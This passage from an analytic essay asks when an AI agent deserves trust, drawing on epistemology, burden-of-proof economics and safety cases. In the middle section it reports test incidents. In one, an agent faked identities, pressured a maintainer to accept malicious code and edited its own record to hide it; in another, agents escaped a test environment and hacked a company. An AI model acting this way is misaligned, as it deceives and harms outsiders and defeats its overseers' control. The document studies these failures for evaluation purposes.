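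Experience with people also transfers badly to AI systems. Adults know many of the ways people go wrong, but AI systems can fail in ways no person would. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a small printed patch that looks to a human like a psychedelic jumble of colours. When researchers placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was there. Even a good record can mislead when conditions change. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, use dragonflies to show how a normally reliable process can produce false beliefs. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, but oil polarises light more strongly, so they land in pools of oil and get stuck.

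The main reasons for trusting strangers by default give little support to trusting AI systems by default. This doesn't mean AI systems are unreliable. A thermometer has no interests and can't be deterred by sanctions, but people sensibly rely on it because someone has checked its readings against known temperatures.

### Reliability without insight into the workings

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 that people could treat opaque computer systems in much the same way, a view they called "computational reliabilism". Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, explain that on this view a person has justification for a belief if it results from a reliable computational process, even if nobody can follow all the steps. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs.

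Durán and Formanek also want explicit reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that a program works as its designers intended and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes in the inputs or assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
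- expert knowledge

This requirement brings computational reliabilism closer to the prior-grounding rule than to the default-and-challenge rule. Before the records agency relied on the agent, someone would need evidence that it stays within its permissions, though no one would have to understand the model's internals.

Smart and colleagues, who were all at Google, think people already take a reliabilist attitude to machine learning without saying so. They borrow an example in which a novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert's belief is justified even though she couldn't describe the mental processes that produced it. A classifier that has processed millions of bird pictures is like the expert, so its opacity does not by itself prevent people from learning from it. But its reliability may not extend to pictures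 unlike those in its training data, and Smart and colleagues warn users to keep checking whether a model still fits the population it serves.

They also argue that reliability can justify believing an output without morally justifying the use of the system. Where the consequences for people are serious, they want robust human processes as a "wrapper" around the machine's outputs. Even if the developer's figure of 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks is correct, that one action might delete a citizen's title to her house. The agency would then owe her a way to object and someone to restore the record, however good the agent was.

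Schmidt and Blatt object that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the computer alone, although a person also has to interpret its output. In their example, a police officer steers a rescue robot through a suspected bomb laboratory, and the screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer could take the label to be beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knew the system's limitations would be more careful. The same output can therefore contribute to a reliable way of forming beliefs in one person and an unreliable way in another. Schmidt and Blatt add that the required rate of true beliefs should depend on the moral stakes, and that most users can't assess the evidence themselves and have to rely on certification. Whether those users should trust the system therefore depends largely on whether they should trust the certifier.

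### How much weight to give an AI system's answer

Users of a system with a good record still have to decide what to do when they disagree with it. Suppose the records agent dates 95% of deeds correctly and a clerk dates 80% correctly. If the clerk follows her own reading whenever they differ, her final answers will be right only 80% of the time, so consulting the agent won't have improved them. This is the appeal of "preemptionism", the view that a reliable authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them.

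Lange rejects preemptionism for AI. An authority can miss something that a layperson knows, and a system's impressive record may lead users to assume that it has considered everything. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an opaque diagnosis also loses her grounds for the conclusion and gains no new ones. In the records example, most of the agent's errors might involve deeds in an old style of handwriting that the clerk reads well. If she overruled the agent on those deeds and followed it on the rest, she would do better than either would alone.

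Lange therefore wants users to weigh a system's output together with their other evidence. His rule tells them to withhold or reconsider deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

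A user who meets none of the four circumstances defers to the system. This fits a little awkwardly with the claim that an output is only one reason among others, because a preemptionist would do the same. In practice, this is a default-and-challenge rule that applies only to systems that meet certain conditions. A system must first show sustained accuracy in its domain, allow continuing checks on its reliability and give users a way to notice when something has gone wrong. Lange thinks that few current systems will easily qualify, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

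The rule also works best for people who can see the system's errors. A clerk may notice that the agent keeps misreading one kind of deed, but the developer is more likely to know whether the agent makes similar mistakes for other customers. Lange is also writing about outputs that people can believe or disbelieve, not about an agent's actions, such as changing a file without permission.

### Koskinen and Peters on trust in opaque systems

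Koskinen starts from the idea that modern science depends on trust between people. No member of a large research team can check everything the others do, so they have to trust each other to be honest and careful. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, because someone you trust can betray you, while a thing you merely rely on can only disappoint you. Scientists also use instruments they don't understand, but on the usual view they are trusting the people who designed and built them, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

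Koskinen argues that AI breaks this chain. She uses Paul Humphreys's notion of "essential epistemic opacity". A process is essentially opaque to people if human limitations prevent them from knowing everything about it that bears on its results. Many machine-learning systems are opaque in this way even to their developers, so no accountable person understands them well enough to take full, informed responsibility for their workings. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe how scientists actually use such systems, but she objects that they justify only reliance, when a community whose members can't check each other's work needs trust.

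Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between people but replies that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a scan, her training and her record of accurate diagnoses. But she can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her, so if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust her either. Peters thinks developers can offer comparable reasons with explanation tools, which estimate how much each feature of an input affected the output. Developers can then test an explanation, for instance by masking the features rated most influential and checking whether the system's performance falls.

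Peters does not think accuracy is enough. He thinks scientists can trust developers if their models are accurate, the relevant experts have verified and validated them, scientists helped to design them, the developers keep monitoring and constraining them, and the explanations are understandable and sufficiently faithful to what the model does. Trust can also come in degrees. Peters worries that Koskinen's view would let developers disclaim responsibility by pointing to the opacity of their own products. In a passage Peters quotes, Koskinen answers that developers remain morally responsible, and in some cases legally responsible, for building tools whose workings they can't vouch for.

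Peters is right that complete transparency is too much to ask, since people don't meet that standard. His comparison with the neuroradiologist is a weaker argument for trusting an AI system by default. People trust her partly because of her training and record, which a developer might match, but also because she can lose her licence and because medicine has long experience of the mistakes doctors make. Peters's own conditions require the developer to do work that substitutes for that background. An agency that accepted his whole argument would still have to check whether the developer in question had done that work.

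A good explanation would not always help the agency either. The dissertation *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust* gives the example of a physician who explains to a patient exactly how she chose the drugs, doses and timings. The patient may lack the expertise to tell whether the explanation supports the treatment. A purchasing official given a page of feature weights could be in the same position.

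### What a default would attach to

Calling the records agent trustworthy leaves out most of what the agency needs to know. An agent that indexes deeds reliably may be unreliable at merging duplicate files, and good behaviour with read-only access doesn't show how it will behave when it can delete things. DeBardeleben argues that the requirements for trusting a system should be stricter when it can make bigger changes, or changes that are hard to reverse. He would put far fewer controls on an assistant that summarises logs than on an agent with permission to submit jobs. Any default for the records agent should therefore specify the model version, tasks, permissions, tools and accompanying safeguards, and Schmidt and Blatt would also include the people who use it.

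Updates make it harder to trust an AI system by default, because a developer can put a different model behind the same product name over a weekend. Colleagues of a clerk who has worked at the agency for ten years can reasonably expect her to behave next week much as she did this week. Discarding everything the agency knows about the system after each update would be excessive, since a fix to the date format probably doesn't affect whether the system takes unauthorised actions. But the old record supports the new version only if there is some reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour. For a new model or new permissions, the developer should at least repeat the tests that supported the original claim.

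Greater capability can be a reason for more caution. A more capable agent may get around a restriction in ways its predecessor never discovered, so the restriction and a clean record under it no longer offer the same protection, as a British government laboratory learned in July 2026.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes a routine test in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Subtracting AISI's figures for two models from its totals gives the following breakdown:

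| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. An agent also left accounts and materials on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. Scientific American reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person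 without specific instructions.

The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking activity. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when the agents understood their actions were real.

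The table does not give a usable failure rate for any of the models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but AISI says the actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left. The 44 clean runs from the other five models are also weak evidence. If those models misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, 44 independent runs would all be clean more than a quarter of the time.

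The results are nevertheless a serious challenge to trusting Mythos 5 by default when it has open internet access and its filters are off. Whether they count against trusting other systems by default depends on what people had assumed about those systems. AISI explains that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also been unclear whether models with alignment training, meaning training to behave as people intend, needed explicit instructions not to target outsiders. AISI carried both assumptions over from older models to newer ones as defaults. It will now require its staff to justify internet access for each test.

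The lesson may apply beyond one model, because two developers' models were involved and DeBardeleben notes that models with similar training data and methods share many weaknesses. He also describes an intrusion earlier in July, when an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol and an OpenAI research prototype escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers disclosed incidents involving the two companies' models on the same day in August. However, these were all cybersecurity tests, and testers tend to give the most capable models the most dangerous tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would misfile a deed.

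For the records agency, the AISI results would be close to a rebutting defeater only if the agency planned to run Mythos 5 in much the same way as AISI did. If its agent used another model, had no internet access and kept its filters on, the results would undercut one possible reason for believing the developer's figure without showing that the figure was wrong. That reason is that a well-trained agent can be expected to stay within its task without being told or forced to. A developer whose claim relied on this assumption would need other evidence, such as tests in which the agent could exceed its permissions and had something to gain by doing so.

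## Placing the burden when one side holds most of the evidence

If the records agent has to earn trust with evidence, the agency must decide what to do if it gets no more evidence and whom to ask for more. The first decision may seem to settle the second. An agency that wants to be 90% sure will reject the agent if it sees no evidence, so presumably the developer has to supply some.

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains why a judge can set how much proof is enough and still require either side to produce it. Suppose an undisputed videotape shows whether a defendant was careless. Both sides have the tape and know what is on it, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. A careful defendant would play the tape, so if nobody does, the court can conclude that the defendant was careless, whether the law requires 1% or 99% confidence.

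### Relying when nobody shows anything more

Let p be the probability, on the evidence the agency already has, that the developer's claim is true. Relying on the agent brings in 200,000 dollars with probability p and loses 1.8 million dollars with probability 1 − p. The agency comes out ahead on average if p × 200,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 1,800,000, which rearranges to:

p > loss ÷ (loss + benefit) = 1,800,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.9

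At p = 0.95, the agency expects to gain 190,000 dollars and lose 90,000, so relying is worth 100,000 dollars. At p = 0.8, it expects to gain 160,000 and lose 360,000, so it should leave the work as it is. The odds it needs depend only on the ratio of loss to benefit. A false claim costs the agency nine times as much as a true one brings in, so the odds that the claim is true must be better than nine to one.

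The criminal standard of proof has a similar rationale. Solum's *You Prove It! Why Should I?* treats burdens of proof as rules for choosing under uncertainty and repeats the saying that it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict one innocent person. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

The calculation simplifies by treating the claim as either true or false, although an agent that took 1.1 unauthorised actions per 10,000 tasks would make the claim false without causing a loss of 1.8 million dollars. It also ignores attitudes to risk. An agency that would go bankrupt if it lost 1.8 million dollars should want more than 0.9.

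A harder problem is that the agency may have no sensible value for p. Solum distinguishes *risk*, where people can estimate the probabilities, from *ignorance*, where they can't. Under risk it is rational to choose the action with the best average result. Under ignorance he finds no generally accepted rule, and he discusses three strategies that people use:

- **Play safe** by choosing the action with the best worst case. The agency would decline, because the worst that can happen if it declines is that nothing changes.
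- **Go for the best outcome.** The agency would rely on the agent and hope for the 200,000 dollars.
- **Treat the possibilities as equally likely.** The agency would set p at 0.5 and decline.

The last strategy depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If the agency counted "true", "slightly false" and "badly false" as three equal possibilities, p would be one third. A salesman who divided "true" into nineteen rates and left "false" whole could raise p to 0.95. Playing safe avoids this trick, but decision theory alone doesn't show that it is more rational than the alternatives. The better argument for playing safe here is that the agency would be risking other people's files.

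### Who should produce the evidence

Hay and Spier regard the burden of production as a way to save money, since a judge who gives one side the job of producing evidence partly relieves the other side of it. Their basic model makes three assumptions:

1. Both parties have access to evidence that settles the question, and both know what it contains.
2. The judge sees all of this evidence or none of it.
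3. Producing it costs little enough that a party will do so whenever it has to in order to win.

If the developer has the burden and its claim is true, it will document the claim, because otherwise it would lose. If the claim is false, the developer would be paying to prove itself wrong, so it stays silent and loses. The challenger never has a reason to spend anything. If the challenger has the burden, she produces evidence only when the claim is false, and the developer spends nothing. The judge reaches the right answer under either rule, so the rules differ only in how much the parties spend on evidence.

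Let q be the probability that the claim is true before either side produces evidence. Placing the burden on the developer costs q × $50,000 on average, and placing it on the challenger costs (1 − q) × $2 million.

| Probability that the claim is true (q) | Average cost if the developer must produce | Average cost if the challenger must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.90 | 45,000 | 200,000 |
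| 0.95 | 47,500 | 100,000 |
| 0.976 | about 48,800 | about 48,800 |
| 0.98 | 49,000 | 40,000 |

The two costs are equal when q is 2,000,000 ÷ 2,050,000, or about 0.976. The developer should produce the evidence if q is below that, and the challenger should if q is above it. Disproving the claim costs 40 times as much as documenting it, so the challenger should have the burden only if the claim is more than 40 times as likely to be true as false.

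At q = 0.95, if the agency could learn nothing more, it would do better to rely on the agent than to decline. The developer should still have to produce its evidence, because relying on the agent without it leaves an average loss of 90,000 dollars from false claims, and the evidence removes that loss at an average cost of 47,500 dollars.

Hay and Spier estimate q by combining how common something is with what the court has already learned. If surgeons are rarely careless, a failed operation is weak evidence that this surgeon was careless, because careful surgeons' operations also fail. An instrument left inside the patient is much stronger evidence, because careful surgeons almost never leave one there. In the records case, odds of 49 to 1 that the claim is true (q = 0.98) put the burden on the challenger. If the agency then learns of an incident that is twice as likely to occur when the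 claim is false, the odds fall to 24.5 to 1 and the burden moves to the developer, which has to produce its evidence.

American courts usually put the burden on the plaintiff, and Hay and Spier think their model explains why. Each side can demand documents from the other, so their costs of presenting evidence are often similar, and most people obey the law. In their example, evidence costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant and 90% of people comply. The plaintiff should then have the burden unless the evidence the court already has is more than six times as likely after a violation as after compliance. With the records agency's cost ratio, the developer should have the burden even if 90% of developers' claims were true, unless the existing evidence favoured its claim by more than about 4.4 to 1.

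Courts make exceptions when one side has much easier access to the evidence. If goods are damaged while someone is storing them for the owner, courts presume that the keeper was negligent, because the keeper is better placed to find out what happened. A debtor who claims to have paid must prove it, because the debtor can produce a receipt more easily than the creditor can prove nonpayment. An AI developer is in much the same position as the keeper.

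### What changes when the challenger is an outsider

The switch at 0.976 rarely applies to an outside challenger, because Hay and Spier assume that she already knows what the evidence contains and only has to pay to present it. A researcher who can only query the agent has to investigate first, so she spends the 2 million dollars whether the claim is true or false. Hay and Spier make the same point about a court that gathers its own evidence. At q = 0.98, the developer's expected cost is then 49,000 dollars and the researcher's is 2 million, and the developer should produce the evidence at any value of q. If the developer has never measured the rate either, it also has to pay in every case, but it pays only 50,000 dollars.

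The third assumption fails as well. Nobody would spend 2 million dollars to disprove a false claim if their only aim was to spare the agency a loss of 1.8 million, so the claim would stand. At q = 0.98, the average loss from relying on the claim without further evidence is 36,000 dollars, which is less than either side's average cost of producing that evidence. An agency that was that confident, and was deciding only for itself, shouldn't ask anybody for more. If ten agencies were considering the same agent, a disproof could save them 18 million dollars together, but each would prefer another to pay for it.

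Rules that let the challenger demand the developer's records would reduce her costs. If they cut the cost of disproof to 200,000 dollars and she knew what to look for, the switch would come at q = 0.8. But Hay and Spier count the cost of searching the other side's files as part of the cost of producing evidence. A developer may know that an archive contains nothing useful, but the challenger has no reason to believe this and may search it anyway.

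The second assumption, that the judge sees either all the evidence or none, depends on each party supplying whatever the other leaves out. But an outsider can't supply test results she has never seen. The burden therefore has to require the developer to disclose its unfavourable results too. Otherwise, the developer could meet it by presenting only the favourable ones.

Putting the burden on the developer can also encourage bad-faith challenges, which the basic model leaves out. Hay and Spier note that a plaintiff with a bad case may sue anyway if the defendant would pay to avoid the expense of proving his innocence. A rival company could similarly challenge the developer just to make it spend 50,000 dollars. This is a good reason not to make the developer start again for each challenger, but since the developer can show everyone the same documents, it is a weak reason never to ask it for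 evidence.

Evidence about AI systems usually accumulates gradually and seldom settles a question at once. Pesendorfer (2006), in a draft with a co-author, models a similar dispute, in which two advocates try to persuade a voter and information keeps arriving as long as either is willing to bear the cost. An advocate with higher costs is less likely to win, and the best burden of proof favours that advocate. This supports placing the burden on the developer without assuming that either side has decisive evidence, although the main model assumes that both advocates know the same things.

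Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, reaches the opposite result by asking how a burden affects what people do before any dispute. He finds that when the evidence concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the *other* party gives the strongest incentives. Hay and Spier find that who bears the burden makes no difference to a defendant's care if the legal standard of care is efficient and their other assumptions hold. Sanchirico's result matters if the rule is meant to make developers build safer agents. But it is hard to see how it would apply when the challenger can't get the evidence, because a developer has little to fear from a burden that its opponents can't meet.

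### What the agency can infer from silence

Perhaps nobody needs to impose a burden, because a sensible buyer would treat a developer's silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this kind of argument in 1981. It applies to *verifiable* information, which the holder can withhold but can't falsify. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines a verifiable message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one. A developer whose agent takes 3 unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks could say "between 0 and 5", or say nothing, but it couldn't say "at most 1".

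Suppose four developers have agents that take 1, 2, 3 and 4 unauthorised actions respectively in 10,000 tasks. Each developer knows its own figure and can publish it at no cost. The agency knows the four figures, but not which developer has which.

1. If everybody stays silent, the agency expects the average, 2.5, from each. The developers with 1 and 2 are better than that, so they publish.
2. The agency now expects an average of 3.5 from the two that are still silent. The developer with 3 publishes.
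3. Only the developer with 4 is left, and its silence gives it away.

Economists call this process "unravelling". The agency learns every figure without asking for any, provided that at each step it takes silence as a sign of a bad enough figure.

Unravelling stops early if publishing is expensive. Suppose it costs 50,000 dollars, and a developer gains 40,000 dollars for each point the agency's estimate falls. The developer with 1 still publishes. The agency then expects an average of 3 from the others, so the developer with 2 would gain only 40,000 dollars by publishing. It therefore stays silent, as do the two developers with worse agents, and the agency would be wrong to assume that every silent developer has the worst agent.

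It also stops early if some developers have nothing to publish. Suppose there are eight developers, two at each rate, and only one of each pair has measured its rate. The developers that measured rates of 1 and 2 publish them. The other six have an average rate of about 2.83, so the developer that measured a rate of 3 can stay silent, because publishing its rate would make it look worse. This difficulty is realistic because frontier developers often haven't measured what outsiders want to know.

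Even with free and complete information, unravelling depends on a sceptical audience. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

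A laboratory game can't show how a professional purchasing committee, which has more at stake, would behave. But an agency that buys an agent once every few years gets little of the repeated feedback that might make it more sceptical. If the records agency kept treating silent developers as average, developers whose agents take 3 or 4 unauthorised actions would never publish, and the agency would expect 2.5 from agents that actually average 3.5. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. An agency can go further by adopting a written rule to treat undocumented claims as unproven, so that the result doesn't depend on how suspicious its officials are.

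### Shin on unequally informed parties

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies an arbitrator who has to set the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff. He finds a simple decision rule for the arbitrator, and it changes with how well informed the two sides are likely to be. The result has these conditions:

- The parties have opposing interests, and the arbitrator relies on what they submit.
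- The arbitrator can verify whatever they submit.
- Neither party can prove how much it knows, so unravelling has no force.
- The arbitrator has some idea of how precise each party's information is likely to be.
- The parties behave according to one class of equilibria. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone, and a game can have several.

A simpler case shows why a rule like this puts the burden on the better-informed party. Suppose the developer has a 90% chance of holding conclusive evidence about its claim, and the challenger has a 10% chance. Each discloses its evidence only if it helps its own side. If the claim is true, both stay silent only when the developer lacks evidence, which happens 10% of the time. If the claim is false, both stay silent only when the challenger lacks evidence, which happens 90% of the time. Silence from both is nine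 times as likely when the claim is false. An arbitrator who initially gave the claim a probability of 0.5 should lower it to 0.1, and an agency that started at 0.95 should lower it to about 0.68, well below the 0.9 it needs. If the two sides were equally likely to hold evidence, their silence would not change either probability.

A developer could escape this inference by convincing the agency that it had never tested for unauthorised actions, because its silence would then no longer suggest bad results. A rule based only on what each party already knows would therefore reward developers for not testing. Hay and Spier's comparison of costs avoids this problem because it uses what each side would have to spend to get the evidence. The developer can get that evidence for 50,000 dollars, so the agency can reasonably hold the developer responsible for choosing not to.

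Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears both parties make their cases with one who investigates alone. Shin finds that hearing the parties works better, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof effectively and so extract more information. Shin (1996), in the working paper of the same title, attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true for a lone investigator.

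The comparison depends on parties being unable to falsify what they submit, as Shin suspected. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) lets them misreport at a cost and finds that an arbitrator's own investigation can then be the better procedure. A developer probably falls between these models. It may be unable to forge its logs without serious risk, but it can choose easy test tasks or define "unauthorised" narrowly. The more room it has to do this, the stronger the case for having the judge investigate as well as hear from the parties.

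### Withheld and destroyed evidence

Courts sometimes draw an *adverse inference*, concluding that evidence would have hurt the party that withheld or destroyed it. Solum gives an example in which Jane has told her friends that her will leaves everything to one of her two sons. After her death, a servant sees one son, Tom, read the will and burn it. Without a will, the brothers would share the estate equally. Tom says he wanted to spare his brother's feelings, but he would profit from burning the will only if it named his brother, so the court can infer that it probably did, which leaves Tom to prove otherwise.

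In Solum's other example, a manufacturer shreds files a few days before a competitor sues it. The manufacturer shreds such files every two years under a standing policy, so the shredding is little evidence of what they contained, and the employees who knew have died. A court can still presume that the files were damaging, but Solum points out that it can't justify the presumption by saying they probably were. It has to give another reason, such as the need to deter companies from destroying evidence or the unfairness of letting the innocent party suffer for the loss.

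An AI developer could be in either position. If its staff read the agent's logs after a complaint and then deleted them, they would have acted much as Tom did. If the logs were deleted after thirty days under an old storage policy, their deletion would be weak evidence about the agent. The agency could still count the missing logs against a developer that knew customers would ask about unauthorised actions and chose to keep no record. But it should recognise that doing so enforces good record-keeping and reveals almost nothing about the failure rate.

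Developers may also have respectable reasons for keeping evidence back, such as protecting other customers' data. How far silence should lower the agency's confidence depends on how often a developer with *good* evidence would withhold it. Assume that a developer with bad evidence always does, and that the agency starts at 0.95 and can learn nothing from the challenger:

| Chance that a developer with good evidence withholds it | Agency's probability that the claim is true, after silence |
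|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.95 |

If the developer stays silent, the agency can still rely on the agent only if that chance is above about 47%. The agency therefore needs to know whether secrecy is normal in such cases and whether the developer's reason covers what it withheld. Customer confidentiality, for example, could explain why a company won't publish its raw logs, but not why it won't give the total number of unauthorised actions.

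### Burdens that nobody can meet

Developers can object that a burden they cannot meet amounts to a ban. The Supreme Court recognised in *Addington v. Texas* that a standard can be too high for anyone to meet. A judge could use such a standard to keep any agent out without admitting that this was the policy. Lawyers call a demand to prove the impossible *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. A patent-holder faces one if she has to show which process a competitor uses inside its own factory. The law can help her by making the competitor show that it used a different process, or by giving her access to its records.

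That remedy works when the other side can get the evidence. In the records case it favours the challenger, because disproving safety is so expensive for her that if she bore the burden, the agency could end up approving the agent whether or not it was safe. Where neither side can get the evidence, as with the shredded files, whoever places the burden also decides who wins. The developer is right that this is a serious power, but leaving the burden on the challenger also exercises it.

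Whether a refusal is a disguised ban depends on how the standard compares with the stakes. If the best obtainable evidence would leave the agency at 0.8, it would lose 200,000 dollars on average by relying on the agent, which is an open and sufficient reason to decline. But if the agency demanded 0.99, it would refuse at 0.95 and give up an expected gain of 100,000 dollars for certainty that its own figures don't require. The developer could fairly ask it to name a loss large enough to justify the higher standard, or else to admit that it doesn't want the agent. The developer could also ask what evidence would be enough. If the agency can't describe any, the objection that its refusal is a disguised ban succeeds.

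Sometimes a developer could meet the burden but can't afford to. A small company might make less than 50,000 dollars from the contract, and would then stay silent even if its claim were true. The agency could offer to reimburse the cost of the evidence if it supported the claim. At q = 0.95, the agency would then gain 150,000 dollars in 95% of cases and decline the agent in the rest, for an average of 142,500. It would expect only 100,000 from relying on the agent without evidence.

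The agency can also narrow the agent's job. If it let the agent index deeds but not alter them, the possible loss might fall to $100,000 and the benefit to $50,000. The threshold would then be two thirds, and a developer whose evidence could never reach 0.9 for the full job might meet the lower threshold for the limited one.

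## What the developer's case has to show

A developer that has to produce evidence could send the agency thousands of pages of test logs and leave officials to work out what the logs prove. In several dangerous industries, companies have to explain what their evidence proves by writing a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties safety cases to deployment "in a given context".

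### From a claim to its assumptions

The writer of a safety case starts with the claim the reader is supposed to accept and divides it into sub-claims that would together establish it. Each sub-claim needs evidence or further sub-claims. Where evidence is missing, the writer should state what the case assumes.

In the records case, the main claim might be that one version of the agent, with the agency's tasks and permissions, takes at most 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks. A sketch of the rest could look like this:

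| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the case still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorised" covers everything the agency would object to | The agency's list of permissions, compared with the rules used in testing | Officials thought of every harmful kind of change |
| The agent kept within the claimed rate in testing | Results from 30,000 test tasks | One task's result did not depend on another's |
| The test tasks resemble the agency's work | A comparison with a random sample of last year's tasks | Next year's work will be similar |
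| The monitor recorded every unauthorised action in the tests | Unauthorised actions that engineers planted for it to find | Real ones look like the planted ones |
| The agent behaves in use as it does in tests | A trial on live work in which clerks approve every action | The agent does not behave better because a clerk is checking |
| The agency will receive the version that the developer tested | Version records and a rule about updates | Nobody changes the software around the model |

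Every argument eventually rests on assumptions, and the last column shows where this one does. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their tests. These include that the developer has considered all the serious threats, that the test tasks are valid stand-ins for the real ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart also think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well.

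A long argument can be too uncertain to rely on even when each step is very likely to be true. If each of the six sub-claims has a 98% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is only about 89%, just under the 90% the agency needs before it relies on the agent. If a sub-claim failed, the main claim could still be true, but the developer would no longer have shown it.

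### Origins in other industries

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring each operator to submit a safety case to the regulator. The operator knows its installation best, and writing the case forces it to think through what could go wrong.

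The first detailed proposals for frontier AI safety cases appeared in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they don't pose unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable, because a safety case can't settle that.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched a safety case for scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. A developer could argue that its model isn't capable of scheming, that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or that other safeguards would stop it. Anthropic also published hypothetical sketches, and stressed that they were neither a commitment nor a plan. These early papers mostly described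 what evidence a developer would need if it ever had to make such a case.

### What 30,000 clean tests would establish

Suppose the records developer runs its agent on test tasks and finds no unauthorised actions. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to ask for 95% confidence, which means running enough tasks that an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

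(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. A run of 10,000 is not enough, because an agent with exactly that failure rate would complete 10,000 tasks without a failure about 37% of the time.

| Unauthorised actions found | Tasks needed to support 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence |
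|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |

The developer should fix the number of tasks and the number of failures allowed before it starts testing. If it plans on 30,000 tasks but extends the test to 47,000 after finding one failure, it gives a bad agent two chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass nearly 8% of the time. Extending the test again after each further failure would raise that chance. So the agency needs to know when the developer chose its stopping point, as well as the final count.

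Developers can also fail the zero-failure test when their claims are true. An agent that takes 1 unauthorised action in 20,000 tasks has half the failure rate the developer claims, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without one. It would need a rate near 1 in 100,000 to have about a 75% chance. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, and a developer with a good agent may prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

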